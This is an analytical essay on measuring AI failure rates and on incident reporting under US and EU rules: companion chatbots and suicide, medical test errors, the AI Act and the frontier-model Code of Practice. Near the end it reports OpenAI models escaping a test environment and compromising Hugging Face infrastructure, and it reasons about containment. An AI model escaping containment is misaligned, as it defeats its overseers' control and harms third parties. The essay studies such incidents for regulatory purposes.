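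There is some evidence that such losses hurt people. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) examined Reddit posts around 30 occasions on which a platform changed or withdrew an AI companion. Expressions of anxiety, stress, grief and suicidal thoughts increased immediately. Suicidal expression increased more when the change did more to break off the relationship. The study included partial changes only if users had protested, which favours changes that went badly, and upset people probably post more. It also covered users of all ages and measured what people wrote, not whether anyone attempted suicide. Even so, the results give a company good reason to plan a withdrawal carefully and follow up afterwards.

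Teenagers might also move to something worse, a concern that a social media expert raised in BBC's *Character.ai to ban teens from talking to its AI chatbots*. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026) found users discussing other platforms on Reddit, and tools for moving to them, but nobody seems to have counted how many minors moved. The effect would depend on where they went. Liao and colleagues, who work mostly for Singapore's media regulator, simulated 960 conversations with suicidal users in mid-2026 and counted harmful behaviours, such as validating hopelessness or supplying methods:

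| Service | Share of conversations with five or more harmful behaviours | Average number per conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Character.AI and Replika (companion apps) | 58–95% | 12.0–17.4 |
| Grok 4.3 | 65–100% | 12.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 28–43% | not stated |
| GPT-5.5 | 10–23% | 2.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10–23% | 1.4 |

On these figures, a teenager in crisis would probably be safer after switching from Character.AI to GPT-5.5, but would gain little by switching to Grok or Replika. The absolute numbers are less reliable than the ranking because one AI model played the users and another, GPT-5.4, graded the conversations. Six experts approved the definitions of harmful behaviour, but their approval doesn't show that GPT-5.4 applied them correctly.

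*Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* describes how easily young people could sign up with a false age. Character.AI promised software that would estimate users' ages from their activity, with an identity check for anyone who disputed the result, but it does not appear to have published the software's error rate. Suppose that 1 million of the 18 million users who said they were adults were children, and that the software caught 80% of them while wrongly flagging 5% of the adults. It would flag 800,000 children and 850,000 adults, and miss 200,000 children.

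Those 200,000 might be worse off than before. Character.AI used to give teenagers who entered their real age a more restricted version of the service. Once entering their real age meant losing the chatbot altogether, the most attached teenagers had the strongest reason to lie, and any who succeeded would get the adult version.

### A narrower claim, as on a drug label

A contraindication on an American drug label means that doctors should not give the drug to a particular group because the risk clearly outweighs any possible benefit. The FDA reserves contraindications for known hazards. When a manufacturer lacks good data on children, the label usually states that safety and effectiveness in them "have not been established". Character.AI's evidence was of the kind that would justify that statement, but the company imposed a restriction as strict as a contraindication. That seems reasonable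 for a product that might contribute to a child's suicide. A drug company generally needs evidence of safety and benefit in children before it may market a drug for them, but Character.AI had let children use its product without first having such evidence.

In either case, the exclusion narrows the group of users for whom the company claims its product is safe. After November 2025, Character.AI no longer had to argue that open-ended chat was safe for a 15-year-old, but removing minors provided no evidence for its remaining claim, that the chat was safe for a 19-year-old. Meetali Jain, a lawyer for several of the families, made a similar point when she told Nolan that the features that create emotional dependence remained in place for adults.

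Excluding minors deals with the cause if teenagers came to harm because of their age, but if the design was at fault, an isolated adult may be at similar risk. The Singapore results are a reason to suspect the design, since four of the six simulated users were adults and Character.AI did badly at both stages of crisis tested. Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* reports that the company added safeguards in 2026, including mental health resources for users who mention suicide and closer monitoring of conversations. But the new owner will still need a safety argument for adults that includes a failure rate, and excluding minors does not provide that.

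### The pull of a named victim

The identifiable victim effect, people's tendency to do more for a known individual than for anonymous people, is an obvious explanation for why a company might act on a single death without knowing the failure rate. Millions of people have seen Sewell Setzer's photograph, but the public doesn't know the names of teenagers whom a chatbot persuaded to call a helpline, or who became severely distressed after losing their chatbot.

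In the best-known experiment, by Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic (2007), people who had just earned $5 gave an average of $2.38 after reading about a named seven-year-old girl in Mali, and $1.14 after reading statistics about hunger in Africa. The effect of identifying a victim looks much weaker across the wider research. Seyoung Lee and Thomas Feeley (2016) combined 41 results and found an average correlation of only 0.05. If half of all people give generously, that means about 52.5% of those who read about an identified victim do so, against 47.5% of those who read about anonymous ones. The effect appeared mainly when the victim was a single child in poverty, shown in a photograph.

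Even that average may be too high. Maximilian Maier, Yik Chun Wong and Gilad Feldman (2023) repeated the 2007 study with about 1,000 Americans and found no effect. Their participants made only hypothetical donations, which might account for some of the difference. But Maier, Wong and Feldman also reanalysed Lee and Feeley's data and found signs that studies with positive results were more likely to be published.

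This research is a poor guide to Character.AI's decision because it concerns small gifts to charity, not the choices of companies or regulators. A simpler explanation is that an identified victim's family can sue and show a jury the chat log. By the end of October 2025, the company faced a federal inquiry and several lawsuits, and a court had let the first one proceed. The day before its announcement, two senators had proposed barring minors from AI companions. The company's board would have had good reason to act even without any special sympathy for Sewell.

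As with ChatGPT, we can learn almost nothing about the failure rate from the number of lawsuits. But people who demand that a company stop often object to the harm regardless of its frequency. A mother who is angry that a chatbot engaged in sexual role-play with a 14-year-old would hardly be satisfied to learn that this happens in one conversation in a million. Her anger is evidence about which harms the public will refuse to accept no matter how rare they are, and the company can't get that evidence from its logs.

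Pressure can also reveal that a risk falls on people who never agreed to it and gain little from it. Character.AI earned the revenue, while parents, many of whom didn't know their children used chatbots, would bear the consequences. A regulator can tell whether an objection is about the failure rate or about values or fairness by asking whether it would disappear if failures were ten times rarer. If it would, somebody has to measure the rate; otherwise, a better estimate won't resolve the disagreement. The people who complain loudest may not speak for everyone affected, though. Teenagers who relied on the chatbots had no lawyers and little influence over the decision to remove them.

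### Companion-chatbot laws

Liao and colleagues write that no mandatory safety standards exist for companion chatbots. That is out of date, although the laws in force are fairly modest:

| Place | In force since | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| New York | November 2025 | Have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts; remind users at least every three hours that they are not talking to a human |
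| California (SB 243) | January 2026 | Publish a protocol for suicidal users; remind known minors every three hours to take a break; take measures against sexual content for them |
| Australia (industry codes) | March 2026 | Keep sexual and self-harm material from children, with age checks where needed |

None of these laws bans minors from companion chatbots. California's governor vetoed a stricter bill in October 2025 because he feared it might amount to a ban, and Character.AI adopted its own ban 16 days later. China has gone further towards regulating companions as a distinct category, and *When AI Companions Disappear* (2026) examines how users reacted when services there withdrew companions as the country moved to national rules.

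California also lets people sue over violations that injure them, which gives companies a reason to follow their own protocols. From July 2027, companies must report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services. These counts will show how often the safeguard operated, but not how often a chatbot missed a suicidal user or encouraged one. To calculate a failure rate, the state would need to require companies to report those failures and the number of conversations in which users expressed suicidal thoughts.

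## European law: expected errors in medical tests and serious incidents in AI

Under the American drug-reporting rule, a reaction listed on the label counts as expected however common it becomes. European law on medical tests also lets manufacturers treat some errors as expected, but they must first document how often those errors happen and tell the authorities if they become more frequent. The EU's newer AI rules borrow much from its medical rules but so far don't include this exemption.

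### Errors that a test maker may expect

Article 82 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/746* (2017) applies to tests on samples from the body, such as laboratory blood tests and home swab tests. Manufacturers must report serious incidents to the national authorities, generally within 15 days, or within 10 if somebody has died. The harm can be indirect. If a blood test misses a woman's infection, her doctor sends her home and she dies, this can be a serious incident.

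Article 82 makes an exception for "expected erroneous results". To use it, the manufacturer must have documented the error in both the product information, which users can read, and the technical documentation, which it keeps for regulators. Both must quantify the error, so a warning about "occasional false negatives" would not be enough. The error must also be subject to trend reporting, which requires the manufacturer to tell the authorities if such errors become significantly more frequent than documented. A manufacturer that meets these conditions does not have to report the woman's death individually, because the exception covers fatal errors too.

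National regulators have set out two further conditions through the Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG), in guidance that is official but not legally binding. Casus Consulting (2024), a regulatory consultancy, reproduces the relevant answer from the November 2024 revision of that guidance. The next revision made only editorial changes, according to Kemp (2025) in *UPDATED*.

One condition is that an expected error should be acceptable when weighed against the test's benefits, and a footnote specifies that this means the benefit to the individual patient. Since a patient whose infection the test missed got no benefit from it, the more sensible reading is that the test was worth taking for someone like her, given what her doctor knew beforehand. On that reading, a manufacturer couldn't defend a test that rarely works in people with weak immune systems by pointing to its good results in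 everyone else.

The other condition is that the manufacturer can show, within the reporting deadline, that the error was an expected one. If it can't, it should report the error as a serious incident. The guidance does not explain what evidence would be enough. Quoting the error rate should not be, because a missed infection looks the same whether it happened by chance or because a batch of tests was stored somewhere too hot. The manufacturer would at least have to check the batch.

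An authority can also overrule the manufacturer. If the woman's doctor reports her death to the authority and the manufacturer replies that the error was expected, the manufacturer has to explain why. If the authority disagrees, it can demand a full report. This safeguard only helps if somebody outside the company reports the death.

### Are 700 misses too many?

Suppose an AI system tests blood samples for an infection. Its stated sensitivity is 87%, meaning it detects the infection in 87% of the people who have it. Over a year, 100,000 people take the test and 5% of them are infected. The test should miss 13% of those 5,000 people, or 650.

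The actual number will vary by chance. If each infected person independently has a 13% chance of a wrong result, the standard deviation is

$$\sqrt{5{,}000 \times 0.13 \times 0.87} \approx 24$$

so 700 misses would be about two standard deviations above the expected number. At the stated sensitivity, a count at least that high would occur about 2% of the time. This is fairly good evidence that the test has become worse, but only slightly worse, since 700 misses correspond to a sensitivity of 86%.

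The manufacturer would probably have to report the increase anyway. According to a draft of MDCG's *Questions and Answers on Trend reporting* (2024), any significant increase in a medical test's expected errors over its stated performance calls for a trend report. The manufacturer chooses the statistical method and the observation period, but must specify both beforehand in its surveillance plan.

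The choice of period affects how small a decline a manufacturer can detect and how soon. A manufacturer that checks every month would expect 54 misses. With an alarm set two standard deviations above that, it would not react until there were about 68, a sensitivity of 84% for that month, and it would have roughly a one-in-four chance of at least one false alarm in a year. A manufacturer that checks once a year can detect a smaller decline, but by then patients may have relied on a worse test for eleven months.

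The stated sensitivity is an estimate. If it came from a study in which the system detected 174 of 200 infections, the true figure could easily be between 82% and 91%, so an unchanged system might miss between 450 and 900 people.

The number of misses is also hard to interpret without other information:

| Situation | Infected people | True sensitivity | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| The test works as stated | 5,000 | 87% | 650 |
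| The test has become slightly worse | 5,000 | 86% | 700 |
| More people are infected than assumed | 5,385 | 87% | 700 |
| The test works badly for one group | 4,500 and 500 | 90% and 60% | 650 |
| The test detects nothing | 5,000 | 0% | 5,000 |

If 5.4% of the people tested are infected instead of 5%, a test that works exactly as stated will miss 700 infections. The manufacturer therefore needs to know how many infected people took the test, as well as how many tests it sold. If the test detects 90% of infections in most people but only 60% in a tenth of them, the total number of missed infections could match the rate stated on the label and so would not prompt a trend report, even though infected people in that tenth are four times as likely as others to get a false negative.

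Most manufacturers can't count their misses anyway. Someone with a false positive often gets a second test, which exposes the error, but someone with a false negative goes home without one. She may recover without learning that she was infected, or fall ill weeks later and assume that she caught the infection after the test. If the manufacturer hears about only one miss in ten, then even a test that detected nothing would lead to only 500 complaints, and the manufacturer might conclude that the test was comfortably below the 650 misses it had allowed for.

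A better method is to use a more accurate test to recheck some of the people who tested negative. If false positives are rare, about 0.7% of the negative results in this example are wrong, so 5,000 retests should reveal about 34 missed infections. If the number of misses had doubled, the same number of retests would reveal about 67, which would be hard to overlook. But 5,000 retests would not be enough to distinguish 700 misses from 650, because the expected difference is only two or three infections. Whether an increase is "statistically significant" thus depends on how thoroughly the manufacturer checks for misses as well as on how well the test works.

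A manufacturer can also avoid trend reports by stating a lower sensitivity. If it had stated 80%, it would have expected 1,000 misses, and 700 would not have led to a report. Hospitals can read the stated figure and choose a better test, which limits how low a manufacturer can set it.

Manufacturers can also add to the list of expected errors. According to the MDCG's draft, a manufacturer that discovers a new kind of error reports it if the incident is serious, adds the error to its risk analysis, and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The error then counts as expected, and the manufacturer includes it in its trend data. PML became an expected event for natalizumab in a similar way, but the FDA had to approve the new label, whereas under the draft the manufacturer makes the first judgement itself.

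### Software that reads scans

An AI system that looks for cancer in a tissue sample comes under the rule for tests, but one that looks for cancer on an X-ray is a medical device under a related law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017). Article 87 exempts "expected side-effects" from individual reports but does not mention expected erroneous results.

MDCG's *Questions and Answers on vigilance terms and concepts* (2023) follows the ordinary sense of "side-effect", defining it as an unintended and unwanted medical manifestation in the human body that results from normal use of a device. A rash under an adhesive sensor fits this definition, but a tumour that the software overlooked does not, because the software did not cause it. The guidance also gives misdiagnosis and delayed diagnosis as examples of indirect harm, which a manufacturer has to report if the consequences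 are serious enough. So the exemption does not seem to cover missed tumours, even if the manufacturer has stated exactly how often to expect them.

A manufacturer might argue that it doesn't need the exemption, because it only has to report "incidents" and an ordinary miss isn't one. The relevant kind of incident is a malfunction or a decline in performance, which the MDCG describes as a failure to achieve the performance the manufacturer intended. A system with a stated sensitivity of 87% arguably performs as intended when it misses 13% of tumours.

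On this argument, a manufacturer would not have to include a missed tumour in a trend report, because trend reporting for medical devices covers only incidents and expected side-effects, and the miss would be neither. A miss on an X-ray would then get less scrutiny than one in a tissue sample. Other duties to monitor performance would still apply, but it is hard to believe that lawmakers wanted this difference. While the question remains open, the cautious course is to report the miss, since the law requires a report whenever the manufacturer is unsure.

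If the AI telephone line from the hypothetical case operated in the EU, it would probably be a medical device too. The developer's written estimate of such deaths would not make the man's death a side-effect, so the developer would probably have to report the death within 10 days.

The rule on reporting trends is also looser for devices than for tests. Under Article 88, a manufacturer has to report an increase in side-effects only if the increase is statistically significant, could have a significant impact on the balance of benefit and risk, and has created or may create an unacceptable risk. A manufacturer could notice a clear increase and not report it because it judges the effect on benefit and risk to be too small. Article 87 also requires manufacturers to quantify side-effects only in the technical documentation, so doctors and patients may never see the numbers.

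A report does not mean that the device has failed. Under Article 89, the authority must consider, among other things, how likely the problem is to recur, how severe the harm is, which people it affects and how much the device benefits them. Under Article 90, the manufacturer must take corrective action after the authorities identify a previously unknown risk, or find that an anticipated one has become frequent enough to significantly change the balance of benefit and risk. The FDA faced a previously unknown risk with natalizumab in 2005, and in later years it had to rule out such an increase in frequency.

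### No exemption yet in the AI Act

Article 73 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents. These systems include safety components in products such as lifts, and stand-alone systems for tasks such as recruitment and credit scoring. The text, available in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 73*, sets reporting deadlines like those for medical tests. The Act defines a serious incident as "an incident or malfunctioning" that directly or indirectly leads to death, serious harm to health or one of several other outcomes, but it does not define "incident".

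The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act*, from September 2025, tries to fill this gap, but it can be read in two ways on expected errors. It describes a malfunction partly as failing to meet the performance the provider stated in its technical documentation. By that definition, an error within the stated rate is not a malfunction. But the Commission's examples of incidents and malfunctions include "misclassifications". "Significant drops in accuracy" are listed separately, which suggests that a single wrong answer can qualify. In another example, an AI system wrongly classifies a patient as low risk and a doctor then overlooks the illness. The draft contains no exception for errors that the provider predicted.

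The provider of an AI system that ranks calls to a fire brigade might document that the system will treat 1 urgent call in 1,000 as non-urgent. If the system handles 50,000 urgent calls a year, it will misjudge about 50, and perhaps 10 of those errors will lead to a death or a serious injury. If such errors count as serious incidents, the provider would have to report each of the 10 separately, investigate it and take corrective action, even if the system performed exactly as documented.

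Requiring providers to report even expected errors makes some sense while the technology is new. Few AI providers have tested their error rates as thoroughly as the makers of a good blood test, and an exemption based on their own estimates would let them leave unreported the deaths that might prove those estimates wrong. But the authority has to take appropriate measures within seven days of each report. If many providers report predicted errors, its staff may take longer to notice a report that describes a new fault.

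The rule for medical tests makes a good compromise by letting a manufacturer agree with the authorities to send periodic summaries of common, well-documented incidents instead of individual reports. With such summaries for the fire brigade's system, an authority could see whether 10 serious delays had become 20 without reading 20 similar accounts. Article 73 has no such provision, so lawmakers would probably have to add one.

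The Act required the Commission to issue its guidance by 2 August 2025. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template* invited comments on the draft until November 2025, and no final version appears to have followed by early December 2026. The draft was plainly unfinished, since its explanation of how Article 73 treats medical devices was followed by "For example" and an ellipsis in brackets.

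The Commission has more time than it expected because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the obligations for high-risk systems in July 2026. The law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. Stand-alone systems already on the market by the first date generally have to comply only if somebody substantially modifies them afterwards. Article 73's reporting duty should in practice follow the same timetable, since it applies only to high-risk systems.

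Medical devices and tests will still be exceptions, because Article 73 limits their reports under the AI Act to breaches of obligations that protect fundamental rights and leaves deaths and injuries to the medical rules. Medical technologies otherwise remain subject to both sets of rules, according to the *AI Digital Health Newsletter* (2026) from MedTech Europe, the industry's trade association. A provider whose software misses a tumour will therefore have to check the device rules to see whether it must report the error, and the side-effect exemption in those rules does not fit such a case.

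### Acceptance criteria for frontier models

The AI Act sets separate obligations for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, if they are capable enough to pose a "systemic risk", roughly a risk of large-scale harm. Developers can show that they comply by following the voluntary 2025 *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, drawn up by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues.

Under Measure 4.1 of the code, a developer must describe how it will decide whether each systemic risk is acceptable. It normally defines measurable tiers of capability, including at least one that the model has not reached. It then adds a safety margin, because its tests may underestimate the model, the model may improve later, and people may get around the safeguards. If a risk is not acceptable, Measure 4.2 requires the developer to make it acceptable before going ahead, which may mean restricting or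 withdrawing the model.

Suppose a developer decides that a model scoring 60% or more on a test of laboratory troubleshooting could help a novice make a biological weapon. It will release such a model only with stronger safeguards. Its new model scores 52%. Better prompting raised an earlier model's score by 10 points, so the developer might choose a margin of 10 points and add the safeguards. With a margin of 5 points, it could release the model without them. The code requires only that the margin be "appropriate", which gives the developer much discretion in choosing it.

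A tier of this kind describes what a model can do. It doesn't include a failure rate, unlike the acceptance criterion for a blood test. The developer must also estimate the probability and severity of harm, but Measure 3.4 allows it to express the estimate as a word such as "moderate". We can't calculate an expected number of deaths from "moderate", so no number of deaths can show that the estimate was too low, as 700 misses can for a blood test.

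An incident can contradict one of the developer's reasons for accepting the risk. Measure 7.2 requires the developer to report those reasons to the EU's AI Office before release. The report must justify in detail why the risks are acceptable and include the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification "would no longer hold".

In the biology example, one such condition might be that a novice completes a specified laboratory procedure with the model's help. Another might be that somebody publishes a method of bypassing the safeguards and it still works a week later. A condition such as "if we learn that the model is more dangerous than we believed" would be much less useful, because the developer would decide after each incident whether it had been met.

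The public may never see these conditions. Under Measure 10.2, developers have to publish only a summary of the report, and only if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. The summary must describe the risk assessment results and the safeguards at a high level, but it doesn't have to list what would defeat the justification. After an incident, the AI Office could hold a developer to conditions that journalists and victims' families may not have seen.

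### Which incidents should reopen the justification?

The code has two tests for this. Measure 7.6 requires a developer to update its report on a model if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its justification "has been materially undermined". One listed example is simply that serious incidents or near misses involving the model or a similar model "have occurred". Measure 1.3 covers the developer's framework, its general rules for managing systemic risks. Besides a yearly review, it calls for a new assessment of the framework after incidents that are "likely to indicate" that the risks from at least one model are unacceptable.

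It makes some sense to re-examine one model more readily than a company's whole framework. But a serious incident can be a single death, and an update under Measure 7.6 takes a good deal of work, because the developer must go through the full risk assessment again, although it can keep the parts that are still appropriate.

If a man kills himself after months of conversation with a chatbot, and its developer suspects that the model contributed, the code requires the developer to tell the AI Office within 10 days. His death may be important evidence about how the model responds to people in distress, but it is hardly evidence about whether the model can help make biological weapons. Read literally, Measure 7.6 would require the developer to reassess both risks, and a developer with hundreds of millions of users might never finish reassessing.

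The drafters probably didn't mean that, since they ask developers to interpret the code in light of its purpose and to keep their effort proportionate to the risk. Under a more workable reading, the developer checks after every serious incident whether any of its reasons for accepting a risk has failed, and repeats the assessment only for the risks affected. This reading brings Measure 7.6 close to the wording of Measure 1.3. It also gives the developer more room to dismiss an inconvenient incident, so the AI Office should expect a written explanation whenever the developer leaves its report unchanged after a death.

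Both measures need to include near misses, because nobody can wait for the worst harms to occur. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from their test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) describes how OpenAI disclosed the incident to the public and the AI Office, and argues that it was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. By late November, the Commission was questioning OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

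This escape matters even without a documented failure rate for such escapes. Any safety argument that relied on the test environment to contain those models was wrong on that point, just as Cruise was wrong about what its cars would do after a collision. Other developers who test similar models in similar environments also have a reason to check those environments, which is presumably why Measure 7.6 mentions similar models.

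Often the claim is less absolute. Suppose a developer is 99% sure that its containment is adequate, and thinks that adequate containment would still let a model escape in 1 year out of 200, while inadequate containment would let one escape in 1 year out of 2. If a model escapes in the first year, the odds that the containment is adequate fall from 99 to 1 to about even. A colleague who shares these assumptions, except that they think adequate containment would let a model escape in 1 year out of 20, would still put the odds at about 10 to 1 that the containment is adequate.

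The two of them agree about what happened but disagree about how often adequate containment fails. A developer that follows Measure 7.2 has good reason to settle this question before release, because once a model has escaped, the developer will be under pressure to conclude that its plan had allowed for an occasional escape.
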